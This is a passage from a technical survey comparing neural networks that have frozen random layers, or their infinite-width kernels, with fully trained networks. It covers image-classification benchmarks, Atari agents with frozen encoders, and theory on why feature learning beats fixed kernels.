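For a fixed total image strength, this sum is largest when the image is a pure wave at the frequency where |F_k| is greatest. Shifting the image changes only the phases of its waves, so the output stays the same. The unit therefore responds most strongly to one frequency, regardless of position, even with an untrained filter. For example, the one-dimensional filter (1, −2, 0.5) multiplies the squared strength of a constant signal by 0.25 and that of a signal alternating between +1 and −1 by 12.25, a ratio of 49.

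A random filter may prefer a frequency that is not useful for the task, but with enough filters the readout can choose among many frequencies. In *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks*, Xue and Roshan (2018) trained a linear classifier on the outputs of 100,000 random filters, each pooled to a single number. With 5 × 5 filters and sign units, the network classified 76.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with the 53.2% they quote for Saxe and colleagues. Even with random weights, this convolutional network was more accurate on these images than a fully connected network with all four hidden layers trained, for which *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* gives a test accuracy of about 58%.

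Xue and Roshan also varied the number of filters. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy kept rising as they added more filters, which is what the theory predicts beyond the peak. Their purely random filters still did worse than those of Recht and colleagues, who used 32,000 image patches as filters. The use of patches may be one reason for the difference, but the two networks also pooled differently.

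On CIFAR-10, adding a second random block of convolution and pooling lowered the accuracy from 76.4% to 70.1% with 5 × 5 filters, and from 75.8% to 74.8% with 3 × 3 filters. Part of the reason may be that sign units push similar inputs apart, but the pooling in each block also discards detail. On STL-10, which has larger 96 × 96 images, the best networks had more than one block. Frozen versions of the standard deep networks ResNet-18 and DenseNet-40 did worse than the wide, shallow network, but their readouts also had far fewer features.

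### Why two early tests disagreed

Two well-known experiments on random filters seem to conflict. Jarrett and colleagues found in 2009 that random filters worked almost as well as learned ones. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues froze the first layers of an eight-layer network at random values and trained the rest. Accuracy dropped quickly with one and two random layers and was close to chance with three or more.

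| | Jarrett and colleagues | Yosinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Caltech-101, a small dataset | ImageNet, 1.28 million training images |
| Network | Two or three layers | Eight layers |
| Random layers | Up to two | One to seven |
| Activation | Absolute value of tanh | ReLU |
| Local normalisation | Layers 1 and 2 | Layers 1 and 2 |
| Trained layers | Classifier | All layers above the random ones |
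| Outcome | Close to learned filters | Near chance from the third random layer |

The experiments overlap only for one and two random layers, so the collapse at the third does not contradict the earlier result. The collapse is also weak evidence about the features themselves, because the later layers had to be trained by gradient descent, which can fail even when a good readout exists. A ridge readout would have avoided that problem. Yosinski and colleagues report that the training loss with three random layers failed to converge, and they suggest that other settings might work much better.

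The third layer was also the first random layer without local normalisation. Badly scaled signals could therefore have caused the failure, but the experiment did not test this.

The size of the dataset may explain the remaining disagreement. A fully trained network overfits more on a small dataset, which makes random filters look better. When Yosinski and colleagues reduced their training set from 1,300 to 1,000 images per class, their network's accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 54.1%, so overfitting was mild on the full dataset. They could not make the comparison on small datasets because training failed to converge with 5 to 100 images per class.

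### Frozen encoders in Atari games

Poor scaling can also hamper a frozen network that feeds several trained layers. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied agents that learn Atari games by trial and error from the screen and the score. An encoder of three random convolutional layers turns each screen into 3,136 numbers. All the layers above it are trained, so these agents are more flexible than a random-feature model.

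The agents can learn to play well, but slowly. In Norton's earlier work, five agents with frozen encoders finished Pong with scores between +16 and +20, on a scale from −21 to +21. They needed at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach an average score of zero as an agent with a trained encoder. In Breakout, three agents with frozen encoders scored 221, 303 and 351, against 388 with a trained encoder. That version of Breakout left out the random repetition of actions that makes the game harder.

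By the end of training, most units in the first trained layer were outputting zero on every screen. A ReLU unit in that state receives no training signal, so it stays at zero. The Pong agents played well with only 3 to 8 of 64 units still active. Widening this layer made little difference. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pong agents with 32, 64 and 128 units in that layer all reached best scores between +19.1 and +20.7, using between 3 and 14 active units. The paper concludes that the task's structure sets the number of active units.

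Norton's later experiments point to the inputs instead. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so the encoder's outputs form a tight cluster far from zero. Norton measures this by the offset, the distance from zero to the cluster's centre divided by the cluster's spread. For an offset r, the average similarity of two feature vectors is r²/(1 + r²). The median offset for Pong was 27.5, which gives a similarity of 0.9987, so the next layer receives almost the same input for every screen. A randomly placed ReLU boundary usually misses such a cluster, which leaves the unit either always on or always off.

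Norton found that a random encoder leaves the offset of its input roughly unchanged, so the encoder does not cause the problem. A formula based on the inputs and layer sizes predicted the median offset to within 25% in all 44 cases tested. The angle formula for wide ReLU layers agrees for very similar inputs, since one layer shrinks a 3° angle by only about half a percent.

Subtracting the average screen from every screen removes most of the offset without changing the game or the encoder's weights. In Pong, this raised the number of active units from between 3 and 6 to between 59 and 63. Every agent with a frozen encoder then reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, about as fast as agents with trained encoders on unaltered screens. Without the subtraction, none reached that score within 50 million steps. In single runs, a trained encoder on centred screens was even faster.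 Much of the apparent disadvantage of freezing the encoder in Pong therefore came from uncentred inputs.

In Breakout, centring also kept more units active, but average training scores did not clearly improve, and agents with trained encoders still scored far higher. When Norton divided the first trained layer's learning rate by 49, 36 to 46 units stayed active in Breakout instead of 9 to 26, but the agents scored lower, perhaps because they learned more slowly. Most of the comparisons rest on one run per encoder and setting. Changing the offset also changed the size of the inputs, so the experiments do not separate the effects of the two.

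## Measured gaps between random and fully trained networks

Much of the apparent disadvantage of Norton's frozen encoders in Pong came from uncentred screens. Similar differences in setup can create or hide a gap between random and fully trained networks on image tasks, so a measured gap means little unless the reader knows what the experimenters held equal.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

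The two networks need the same architecture, training images, preprocessing, augmentation and loss, so that they differ only in which layers train. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images.

The effect of random initial weights is harder to equalise. These weights make a trained network's predictions vary from one training run to another. Averaging the predictions of several networks in an ensemble removes much of this variation. An infinitely wide random layer has no such variation, so its kernel can beat a single trained network even if training has improved the features.

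Trained networks also have more settings to tune than kernels do. Once the architecture is set, the main choice left for a kernel is the ridge penalty, while a trained network's accuracy also depends on the learning rate (the size of each gradient step), when training stops, and weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of all the weights). In *Is deeper better?* (2020), a deep network beat a shallow one at small learning rates, but the shallow one won when each used its best rate. At sufficiently small rates, the test error approached that of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). An experiment that allows only small learning rates may therefore effectively compare two kernels.

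### Three architectures on CIFAR-10

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with their infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for tuning. The fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 units. The two convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels, but one gave every image position its own readout weights, while the other averaged over positions before the readout. All three used ReLU units and squared loss.

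The researchers trained the base networks with a small learning rate and no weight decay until the networks fitted nearly all the training images. They chose the ridge for the kernels using the tuning images. The NNGP score is the limit that the score of a random-feature model of the same architecture approaches as the model gets wider.

| Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
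|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP kernel | 58.6 | 66.7 | 78.0 |
| Trained, base settings | 47.8 | 56.7 | 80.3 |
| Trained, best settings | 55.9 | 77.5 | 84.2 |
| Ensemble of 64 base networks | 58.1 | 67.3 | 84.1 |
| NNGP, whitened images | 59.7 | 69.4 | 83.5 |
| NNGP, whitened and augmented | 62.4 | 73.2 | 84.8 |
| Trained, tuned and augmented | 69.4 | 85.6 | 86.7 |

At base settings, the kernel leads the trained network by about ten points on the fully connected architecture and on the convolutional architecture without pooling, but trails by two with pooling. However, the kernels had a tuned ridge penalty, while the base networks had no tuned penalty. When the networks use the best learning rate, weight decay and stopping time, the kernel's lead on the fully connected architecture shrinks to 2.7 points, and the trained network leads by eleven points on the convolutional architecture without pooling.

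Early stopping accounts for much of that reversal. In the version that multiplies each layer's sum by a factor like 1/√N, weight decay alone raised accuracy only from 60.7% to 61.3%, but adding early stopping raised it to 75.9%. In the more common version, which puts the factor into the weights, the same combination reached only 67.1%. The two versions can represent the same functions, but their weights differ in size, so weight decay penalises the layers differently. Lee and colleagues leave open why learning rate, weight decay and early stopping interact so strongly.

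Whitening removes correlations between pixels and gives all directions in the data equal variance. Full whitening hurt both kernels and trained networks, but partial whitening with a tuned strength improved the pooled kernel by 5.5 points. Partial whitening also raised the pooled base network from 80.3% to 84.9%, so the trained network stayed ahead by about 1.5 points. Comparing the whitened kernel with the unwhitened network would have put the kernel ahead.

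The kernel's remaining lead on the fully connected architecture also depends on how the network is trained. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best trained network reached 59.0%, about level with the kernel. With augmentation, the trained network led by seven points.

Part of that seven-point gap came from how the kernels used the extra images. Lee and colleagues fitted separate kernel predictors to 50 augmented versions of the training set and averaged them, so no predictor learned from all the images at once. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) fitted one fully connected kernel to a training set expanded twentyfold by augmentation. The kernel reached 64.1%, still about five points below the trained network.

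### Why the architecture changes the sign

The fully connected base networks are less accurate than their kernel mainly because their predictions vary from one network to the next. Averaging 64 of them raises accuracy from 47.8% to 58.1%, almost the kernel's score. Subtracting each network's initial output from its predictions removes another source of randomness and raises a single network's accuracy to 53.2%. At base settings, training the hidden layers gives no clear advantage over random ones once predictions are averaged.

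A convolutional network without pooling uses the same filters at every position, so shifting an image shifts its features. The network's infinite-width kernel lacks this advantage. The kernel compares only patches in the same place, so its predictions would be the same if every position had its own filters.

Lee and colleagues shifted the test images to check whether trained networks benefit from weight sharing. A wide network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrower network with 128 channels and weight decay lost it much more slowly. This fits their finding that networks of intermediate width did best in the version with the separate scaling factor. The drop in performance at larger widths was not double descent, because all the networks had more weights than they needed to fit the training set.

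Pooling makes the kernel tolerant to shifts without training, which helps explain why the kernel's score rises by 11 points while the best trained score rises by only 7. Trained networks still do better, and averaging does not close the gap because ensembles of trained networks improve too.

### Why training only the readout can beat the tangent kernel

Lee and colleagues found that the NNGP kernel usually did better than the NTK, even though the NTK describes gradient descent on all the layers and the NNGP describes training only the readout. Without whitening, the NTK scored about 58.3%, 66.8% and 77.0% on the three architectures, against 58.6%, 66.7% and 78.0% for the NNGP. The largest difference came with augmentation and no pooling, where the NNGP scored 73.2% and the NTK 70.5%. The NNGP also did better in many tests on CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, and needed about half the memory and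 computation.

The result is less surprising because neither kernel includes feature learning. For fully connected ReLU networks, the NTK falls faster than the other kernel as the angle between inputs grows, so it gives more weight to rapidly varying functions. This is a disadvantage if the labels change slowly across similar images. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They found that the ranking depends on giving each kernel its own ridge penalty and computing the pooled kernel in double precision. In single precision, rounding errors overwhelm the pooled kernel's smallest eigenvalues at around 10,000 examples.

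### Kernel records since 2020

The scores in the table are no longer the best for fixed kernels. Shankar and colleagues reached 89.8%, also in 2020, with a kernel for a deeper convolutional design called Myrtle, but they tuned it on the test set. Adlam and colleagues reached 91.2% in 2023 by expanding the 50,000 training images to a million through augmentation. They list 96.0% for a trained Myrtle network, so their kernel still made more than twice as many errors. That trained score dates from 2020 and understates what trained networks can do now.

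Later kernel methods have come closer to the accuracy of trained networks by no longer keeping the kernel fixed. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (2024) reports 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Deep kernel machines adapt their kernels to the training labels, so this result is weak evidence about frozen layers. The paper still gives 91.2% as its comparison figure for NNGP-based methods.

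The gap can be much smaller when neither the kernel nor the trained network uses augmentation. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 classes, Adlam and colleagues' kernel scored 44.7%. They quote 43.1% for a trained ResNet-18 and 45.4% for a trained ConvMixer-16, both without augmentation. Their Myrtle kernel scored 89.5% after learning from 1.6 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, while a trained ResNet-18 scored 89.4% on test images of the same kind. The trained networks' architectures differ from the kernel's, so these close scores do not isolate the effect of training.

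The comparison on molecules was more closely matched. Adlam and colleagues built a kernel from a graph network, which passes information along chemical bonds, and used it to predict biological activity. Its average precision was 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two simple trained graph networks and 0.301 for the best trained model. On a protein benchmark, a convolutional kernel beat the best earlier result in three of six tests and lost in the other three. The researchers tuned the choice between the NNGP and the NTK, so a frozen network with a trained readout might not match all these scores.

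Computing power limits how far these records can be extended. For CIFAR-10, the Myrtle kernel takes about 300 GPU hours to compute, while a simple kernel takes less than a minute. The kernel matrix for five million images fills about 100 terabytes. With pooling, the computation needed to compare two images grows with the square of the number of pixels, so each comparison would take 2,401 times as much computation for images of the usual ImageNet size as for those in CIFAR-10.

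### Widening a network and its linearised copy

If a gap comes from the limited width of the frozen model, it should close as both networks get wider. Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, tested this on AlexNet and LeNet, a small convolutional network, by comparing each with its linearised copy, the first-order expansion around its initial weights.

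The linearised copy's fixed features are the gradients of the output with respect to each weight, so it is not a random-feature model in the sense of a frozen network with a trained readout. LeNet has about 60,000 weights at its standard width, so its copy has about 60,000 of these tangent features, far more than the number of hidden units that feed the readout.

| Images | Network | Width | Linearised (%) | Trained (%) | Gap (points) |
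|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | standard | 93.2 | 99.2 | 6.0 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 60 times wider | 98.9 | 99.4 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | standard | 42.3 | 62.5 | 20.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 60 times wider | 65.6 | 78.8 | 13.2 |
| Ten kinds of snake | AlexNet | standard | 35.2 | 53.8 | 18.6 |
| Ten kinds of snake | AlexNet | 4 times wider | 39.2 | 57.0 | 17.8 |

On MNIST the gap almost closed because the trained network had little room to improve. On CIFAR-10 the extra width raised the linearised copy by 23 points and the trained network by 16, so most of the gap remained. Samarin and colleagues conclude that feature learning matters more on the harder dataset.

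Some of the gap may reflect poor fitting. At standard width, linearised LeNet classified only 42.9% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly. Many of its tangent features are nearly redundant, so gradient descent makes little progress in some directions. A better solver might raise the training accuracy, though not necessarily the test accuracy. Most of the scores also come from single runs. The snake test had only 500 images, so the small change in the gap on that test could easily be due to chance.

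### How the gap changes with more data

The gap in error between two models can widen or close as the training set grows, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured how quickly each model's error falls with more data in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained a Myrtle network and its tangent kernels to distinguish dogs from horses in synthetic images, using the same optimiser and settings. In each case the error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples.

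| Model | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| Tangent kernel of the finite network | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |

If these power laws continue, more data will lower the infinite-width kernel's error plateau but widen the relative gap between the kernel and the trained network. A hundredfold increase in data would raise the ratio of the kernel's error to the network's by about 54%.

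The trained network kept the better exponent when Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate, removed momentum, used the whole training set for each gradient step, or trained to convergence. Its exponent ranged from 0.262 to 0.333. They did not measure the NNGP kernel, whose exponent could differ. Adlam and colleagues found that kernel exponents depend strongly on architecture. Kernels improved faster with convolution, and faster still with pooling.

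With 4,000 training images, the finite network's tangent kernel kept improving as the network got wider, while the trained network improved at first and then got worse. The decline was clearer on a house-number task with 1,000 images and widths up to 4,096. Vyas and colleagues had scaled the weights so that all the models approach the same infinite-width limit, so a trained network that beats this limit at moderate width must lose its advantage as it gets wider. Lee and colleagues usually found that wider trained networks did better, perhaps because theirs were still far from the limit for 45,000 training images.

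### When images suit a fixed kernel

The gap also depends on the kind of variation in the images. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues) compared a trained network with 4,096 hidden units and a random-feature model with 321,126 units on Fashion-MNIST, so that both had about the same number of trained weights. Their accuracies were similar on the original images.

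The researchers then added noise to the fine detail of both the training and the test images. The random-feature model and the infinite-width kernels lost accuracy quickly, while the trained network lost much less. In ordinary images, broad patterns of light and dark account for most of the variation and carry much of the information about the class, so a fixed kernel gives large eigenvalues to useful functions. Noise in the fine detail adds variation that is irrelevant to the class, and the kernel cannot learn to ignore it.

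A second experiment kept the fine detail and replaced the broad patterns with random ones that had the same mean and covariance. Again the kernels lost accuracy much faster than the trained networks, both for fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. These were tangent kernels, but the first experiment included a readout on frozen features and gave the same ranking. A near-tie on a standard image dataset may therefore disappear when the informative directions no longer have the largest variance.

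### When learned features do worse

Training can also make the features worse. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* that fully connected networks classified images from several standard datasets less accurately when they learned features than when they stayed close to their tangent kernel. They averaged the feature-learning networks over different initial weights, so random variation in those weights does not explain the difference.

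They explain this by the shape of the fitted function. When a one-hidden-layer ReLU network learns features, either from small initial weights or with weight decay, many units end up pointing in the same few directions, so the prediction depends on a small number of kinks, at most about one per training example. This is efficient if the target depends on only a few input directions. If the target varies smoothly in many directions, the kinks make the prediction too rough. A kernel's prediction is smoother because it averages over units pointing in every direction.

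Petrini and colleagues calculated the effect for random targets on a sphere. A number ν measures the target's smoothness: its mean squared change between nearby points grows as the distance to the power 2ν. With noiseless data, the error falls as n^(−β), where

β = min(2(d − 1) + 6, 2ν)/(d − 1) for frozen random features,

β = min(2(d − 1) + 2, 2ν)/(d − 1) for the NTK,

β = min((d − 1) + 3, 2ν)/(d − 1) for learned features.

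For very smooth targets in three dimensions, the exponents are 5 and 3 for the two kernels and 2.5 for learned features. In 101 dimensions they are 2.06, 2.02 and 1.03, so the kernels' exponents are nearly equal and about twice that of learned features. For rough targets, 2ν is the smallest term, so all three methods have the same exponent. In 101 dimensions, the kernels gain an advantage only when ν exceeds 51.5, which requires a very smooth target. The derivation is partly heuristic, but simulations supported it.

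The link between random functions on a sphere and images rests on separate measurements. Slightly stretching or bending an image usually doesn't change the class of the object in it. Petrini and colleagues found that the predictions of fully connected networks changed more under such deformations when the networks had learned features. Convolutional networks that learn features do better than their kernels, so whether learning features hurts performance depends on the architecture as well as the images.

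Learned features can also fail when some training labels are wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, replaced a share of the training labels with random ones and trained seven combinations of network and dataset, in most cases until the networks fitted nearly all the labels. They then used the same corrupted labels to train simple classifiers, called probes, on the hidden layers of the trained networks and of untrained copies. They scored the probes on correctly labelled test images.

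One probe describes each class by a subspace that contains 99% of the variation in its features, and assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's features. At a corruption rate of 80%, this probe did better on the random network than on the trained one in three of the seven combinations: fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet. A linear probe with one direction per class did better on the random network only for AlexNet. At low corruption rates, both probes did better on the trained network in every combination.

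With ten classes and 80% of labels replaced at random, about 28% are still correct because some replacements match the original, and each wrong class accounts for only 8%. A probe that summarises whole classes can therefore average out many of the errors. A network that fits every label has to change its hidden layers to separate images that belong together, while a frozen layer keeps the similarities it started with.

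These results do not show that a ridge readout on random features would outperform trained networks in the same cases, because the subspace probe is quadratic in the features and the researchers chose the best layer for each network by its test accuracy. A network whose training was stopped early would also have been a fairer comparison, since test accuracy usually peaked before the networks memorised the wrong labels. At the higher corruption rates, however, the subspace probe on some early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 beat the highest test accuracy that the trained network reached during training on CIFAR-10.

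## Why training the hidden layers can beat any width

A fully trained network can beat a frozen one for two reasons. The frozen layer may have too few random features to represent the target, which extra width fixes. Or its kernel may need more examples than the training set contains, in which case the error remains even in the infinite-width kernel limit. Theorists separate the two causes by assuming unlimited data in one calculation and unlimited width in another.

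### Too few random features

*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) assumes unlimited data, so only width limits the result. The inputs have d independent standard normal coordinates, and the target is a quadratic function, f*(x) = c + xᵀBx, where B is a symmetric d × d matrix. The eigenvectors of B are the directions along which the target curves, and the eigenvalues β₁ ≥ β₂ ≥ … measure how strongly it curves along each. Every hidden unit squares its weighted sum.

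They compared random features, tangent features (here only those of the hidden weights) and a network with trained hidden weights. When N and d are large, the test errors, as shares of the target's variance, are

random features: 1 − T · N/(N + d),

tangent features: (1 − N/d)² + T(N/d)(1 − N/d),

trained hidden weights: 1 − (β₁² + … + β_N²)/‖B‖².

Here ‖B‖² is the sum of all the squared eigenvalues, and T = (Σβᵢ)²/(d‖B‖²) is the share of the target's variance that depends only on the length of the input. The second and third formulas hold for N < d, and both errors are zero when N ≥ d. The third also requires that no eigenvalue is negative.

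The simulations used d = 450 and eigenvalues from an exponential distribution, which gives T = 1/2. They agreed closely with the formulas, which give these errors:

| Width N | Random features | Tangent features | Trained hidden weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 225 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 450 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,500 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

Random features do badly here because a few thousand of them can produce little besides ‖x‖². Each unit's squared sum contains roughly the same multiple of ‖x‖², so the readout can obtain ‖x‖² by averaging many units. Other quadratic functions need more units, since a quadratic function of 450 coordinates has 101,475 independent coefficients. If the target curves upwards in half the directions and equally downwards in the other half, T is zero, and random features at these widths do no better than predicting the mean.

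This gap closes with width, and a frozen layer of 101,475 units would have zero error because the squares of that many random sums generally span every quadratic function. The trained network needs only 450 units, but it has 202,500 hidden weights to fit, so in this example training reduces the number of units but not the number of trained weights.

### How a trained unit finds a direction

Training saves units because each unit can turn towards a direction that matters. Suppose the readout weights stay at 1 and the network's constant term matches the target's mean. The expected squared error is then 2‖B − Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ‖², and gradient descent moves each wᵢ in proportion to

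(B − Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ)wᵢ.

While the weights are small, the sum has little effect, and the component of wᵢ along each eigenvector of B grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. If two directions have eigenvalues 2 and 1, the component along the first grows a hundredfold in the time the other takes to grow tenfold. The unit therefore turns towards the direction of strongest curvature. Once the units have fitted that direction, the difference in brackets no longer contains it, and the remaining error turns them towards the next direction.

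Ghorbani and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent with small steps and fresh examples ends up fitting the N most important directions from practically any random start. Tangent features fit the target only along the directions spanned by the random initial weights, so they need N = d to reach zero error.

Random weights work much better when their distribution already favours the right directions. If the hidden weights have covariance Γ, the random-feature error tends to

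1 − (Tr ΓB)²/(‖Γ‖²‖B‖²)

as N/d grows. This limit is zero only if Γ is proportional to B. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Linearized Two-Layers Neural Networks in High Dimension*, illustrate the same point with the cubic target Σᵢ (xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ) in 30 and 50 dimensions. Tangent features with weights in uniformly random directions did not beat predicting the mean. The researchers then placed each hidden unit along a randomly chosen coordinate axis, froze it and trained only the readout, and the error fell far below that level. Those weights were random too, but choosing their distribution required knowing the target.

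### A neuron that random features cannot approximate

For some targets, even a polynomial number of random features is too few. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) considers standard normal inputs and a target that is a single ReLU neuron, max(0, w* · x + b*). The model predicts Σᵢ uᵢfᵢ(Wx), a weighted sum of N features, where the rows of W are random unit vectors. The functions fᵢ can be anything, including the upper layers of a deep network, as long as each feature's root-mean-square size is at most exp(c₂d).

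The constants c₂ and c₃ do not depend on d. For every sufficiently large d, there is a bias b*, of size at most 6d⁴ + 1, with the following property. For every weight vector w* of length d³ and every choice of the functions fᵢ, with probability above 1 − exp(−c₃d) over the draw of W, a mean squared error of at most 1/50 requires

N · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(c₃d)/(200d⁴).

Either the width or the largest readout weight must therefore grow exponentially with d. A second theorem drops the assumption about W and covers features from any fixed distribution, including kernel functions K(x, xⱼ). Here the neuron that is hard to approximate depends on the distribution, so the theorem does not prove that every direction is hard.

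The proof adds up about 6d² ReLUs with the same direction and different biases to form a periodic function of w · x. If w has length d and a random direction, this function is almost uncorrelated with any fixed function, and the squared correlation shrinks exponentially with d. Features chosen independently of w therefore cannot approximate the sum unless there are exponentially many of them or their weights are enormous. If random features could approximate each ReLU, they could also approximate the sum, so at least one of the ReLUs must be hard to approximate too. By symmetry, a ReLU with the same bias is equally hard to approximate in every direction.

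The bound applies only when the required error is very small relative to the size of the target. Yehudai and Shamir show how to trade the length of w* against the error, and for a neuron with weights of length 1, the bound covers only root-mean-square errors below 1/(50d³), or 0.00000002 when d = 100. The theorem also bounds only the product of width and weight size. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture, but do not prove, that the condition on the weights is unnecessary. They also cite proofs that gradient methods can learn a single ReLU neuron, but note that those proofs usually leave out the bias.

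At ordinary accuracy, polynomial width is enough. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, study functions on the cube [−1, 1]^d whose slope never exceeds L. To approximate any such function with root-mean-square error ε, the width must be roughly the exponential of the smaller of

(L²/ε²) log(dε²/L² + 2) and d log(L²/(ε²d) + 2).

Their upper and lower bounds agree up to constant factors in the exponent. If L/ε stays fixed as d grows, the first expression is smaller and the width is a power of d. If L/ε grows at least as fast as √d, the width is exponential in d. Yehudai and Shamir's neuron is in the exponential case because its slope is d³ and the permitted error is fixed.

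The lower bound of Hsu and colleagues holds however large the readout weights are. N features span at most N dimensions, so they cannot closely approximate most members of a much larger family of mutually orthogonal waves. But because the hard functions are waves, this argument does not settle the conjecture about a single ReLU. A polynomial width can also be impractical, because the exponent of d grows as L²/ε², which is 100 for a slope L of 1 and an error ε of 0.1.

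### Too few examples for a fixed kernel

A single neuron also shows the shortage that width cannot fix. Misiakiewicz and Montanari take inputs uniform on a sphere of radius √d and a target σ(w* · x) plus noise, where w* has length 1. They train a network with one hidden unit of the same form. Their result assumes that σ is bounded and strictly increasing, and that its first three derivatives are bounded. If the number of examples n is at least C · d log d, the training error has a single minimum, gradient descent finds it, and the test error beyond the noise is at most C√(d log n/n). The constant C depends on σ and the noise level.

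With d = 1,000, d log d is about 7,000, or roughly seven times the unit's 1,000 unknown weights, ignoring the constant. A rotation-invariant kernel has to learn 500,000 quadratic modes and 167 million cubic ones, by the earlier count of d^ℓ/ℓ! modes of degree ℓ, even though the only unknown in the target is a direction.

The remaining error depends on how much of the target's variance comes from each polynomial degree. One example is the ReLU target max(0, z), where z = w* · x is close to standard normal when d is large. The Hermite polynomials He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z and He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3 are uncorrelated when z is standard normal. The degree-k part of the target therefore has variance h_k²/k!, where h_k is the average of max(0, z)He_k(z).

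Only positive values of z contribute to these averages. Over that half of the distribution, z, z³ and z⁵ contribute 1/√(2π), 2/√(2π) and 8/√(2π), while z² and z⁴ contribute 1/2 and 3/2. This gives

h₁ = 1/2,

h₂ = (2 − 1)/√(2π) = 0.399,

h₃ = 3/2 − 3/2 = 0,

h₄ = (8 − 12 + 3)/√(2π) = −0.399.

The variance of the whole target is 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341, and dividing by it gives the shares below.

| Part of the ReLU target | Variance | Share | Modes to learn, d = 1,000 |
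|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.250 | 73.3% | 1,000 |
| Quadratic | 0.080 | 23.3% | 500,000 |
| Cubic | 0 | 0% | 167 million |
| Quartic | 0.007 | 1.9% | 42 billion |
| Higher | 0.005 | 1.4% | still more |

When n lies well between d and d², the kernel learns only the linear part, so its error beyond the noise is about 27% of the target's variance. Between d² and d³, this error is about 3%, and it remains there until n approaches d⁴ because the target has no cubic part to learn. These lower limits on error hold at any width, and also for the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network, which is rotation-invariant too.

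The theorem about gradient descent does not cover the ReLU, which is neither bounded nor smooth. The comparison still holds for the ReLU, because the kernel's error has a lower bound for every σ that is not a polynomial, and Yehudai and Shamir cite separate proofs that gradient methods can learn ReLU neurons from normally distributed inputs.

### Why infinite width need not prevent feature learning

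These results imply that widening a trained network with the usual factor 1/√N eventually makes it worse. One trained unit can learn the target from about d log d examples, but a very wide trained network behaves like its tangent kernel and cannot learn the target from that many.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari trace the problem to multiplying the output by 1/√N. If the factor is 1/N instead, and the step size grows in proportion to N, each unit's weights move by an amount that does not shrink with width. The limit of this "mean-field" scaling is no longer a kernel method. A partial differential equation describes how the distribution of hidden units changes during training.

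For a single-neuron target, three numbers describe each unit: its readout weight, the component of its hidden weights along w*, and the length of the rest. The length is enough because the other directions are interchangeable. Misiakiewicz and Montanari report that numerical solutions of the equation reduced to these three numbers reach the target. This implies that very wide networks with the 1/N factor learn the target from a number of examples proportional to d. They do not give a full proof, and their sketch of how error changes at intermediate widths is partly conjecture.

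### Data concentrated in the directions that matter

The counts of 500,000 and 167 million assume that the inputs vary equally in every direction. Ghorbani and colleagues, whose noisy Fashion-MNIST images widened the gap between kernels and trained networks, also analysed inputs with unequal variances. Their target depends on d₀ signal coordinates, each with variance r². The other d − d₀ coordinates have variance 1 and no effect on the target. A rotation-invariant kernel then behaves as if the input had

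d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

dimensions. Learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes a little more than d_eff^ℓ examples, and a frozen layer needs a little more than d_eff^ℓ units to represent it.

For d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the scale for quadratic functions changes as follows.

| Variance of each signal coordinate, r² | Effective dimension | d_eff² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,000,000 |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 |
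| 64 | 16 | 256 |

At r² = 64 the kernel does about as well as if it had received only the 16 signal coordinates, and a stronger signal does not improve it further. A network with trained hidden weights can reach the same best error at any r², because its units can ignore the other coordinates whatever their variance. The advantage of training therefore shrinks as the signal gets stronger. Some of it can remain, because when the target varies along only one of the 16 directions, a network that can find that direction still does better.

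The simulations used the same dimensions, about a million examples, and degree-four targets with no linear part. Trained networks approximated the targets much better than either random features or tangent features did. With equal numbers of trained weights, random features also did better than tangent features. A tangent model has d weights per unit, but only about d_eff of them help when the signal is strong.

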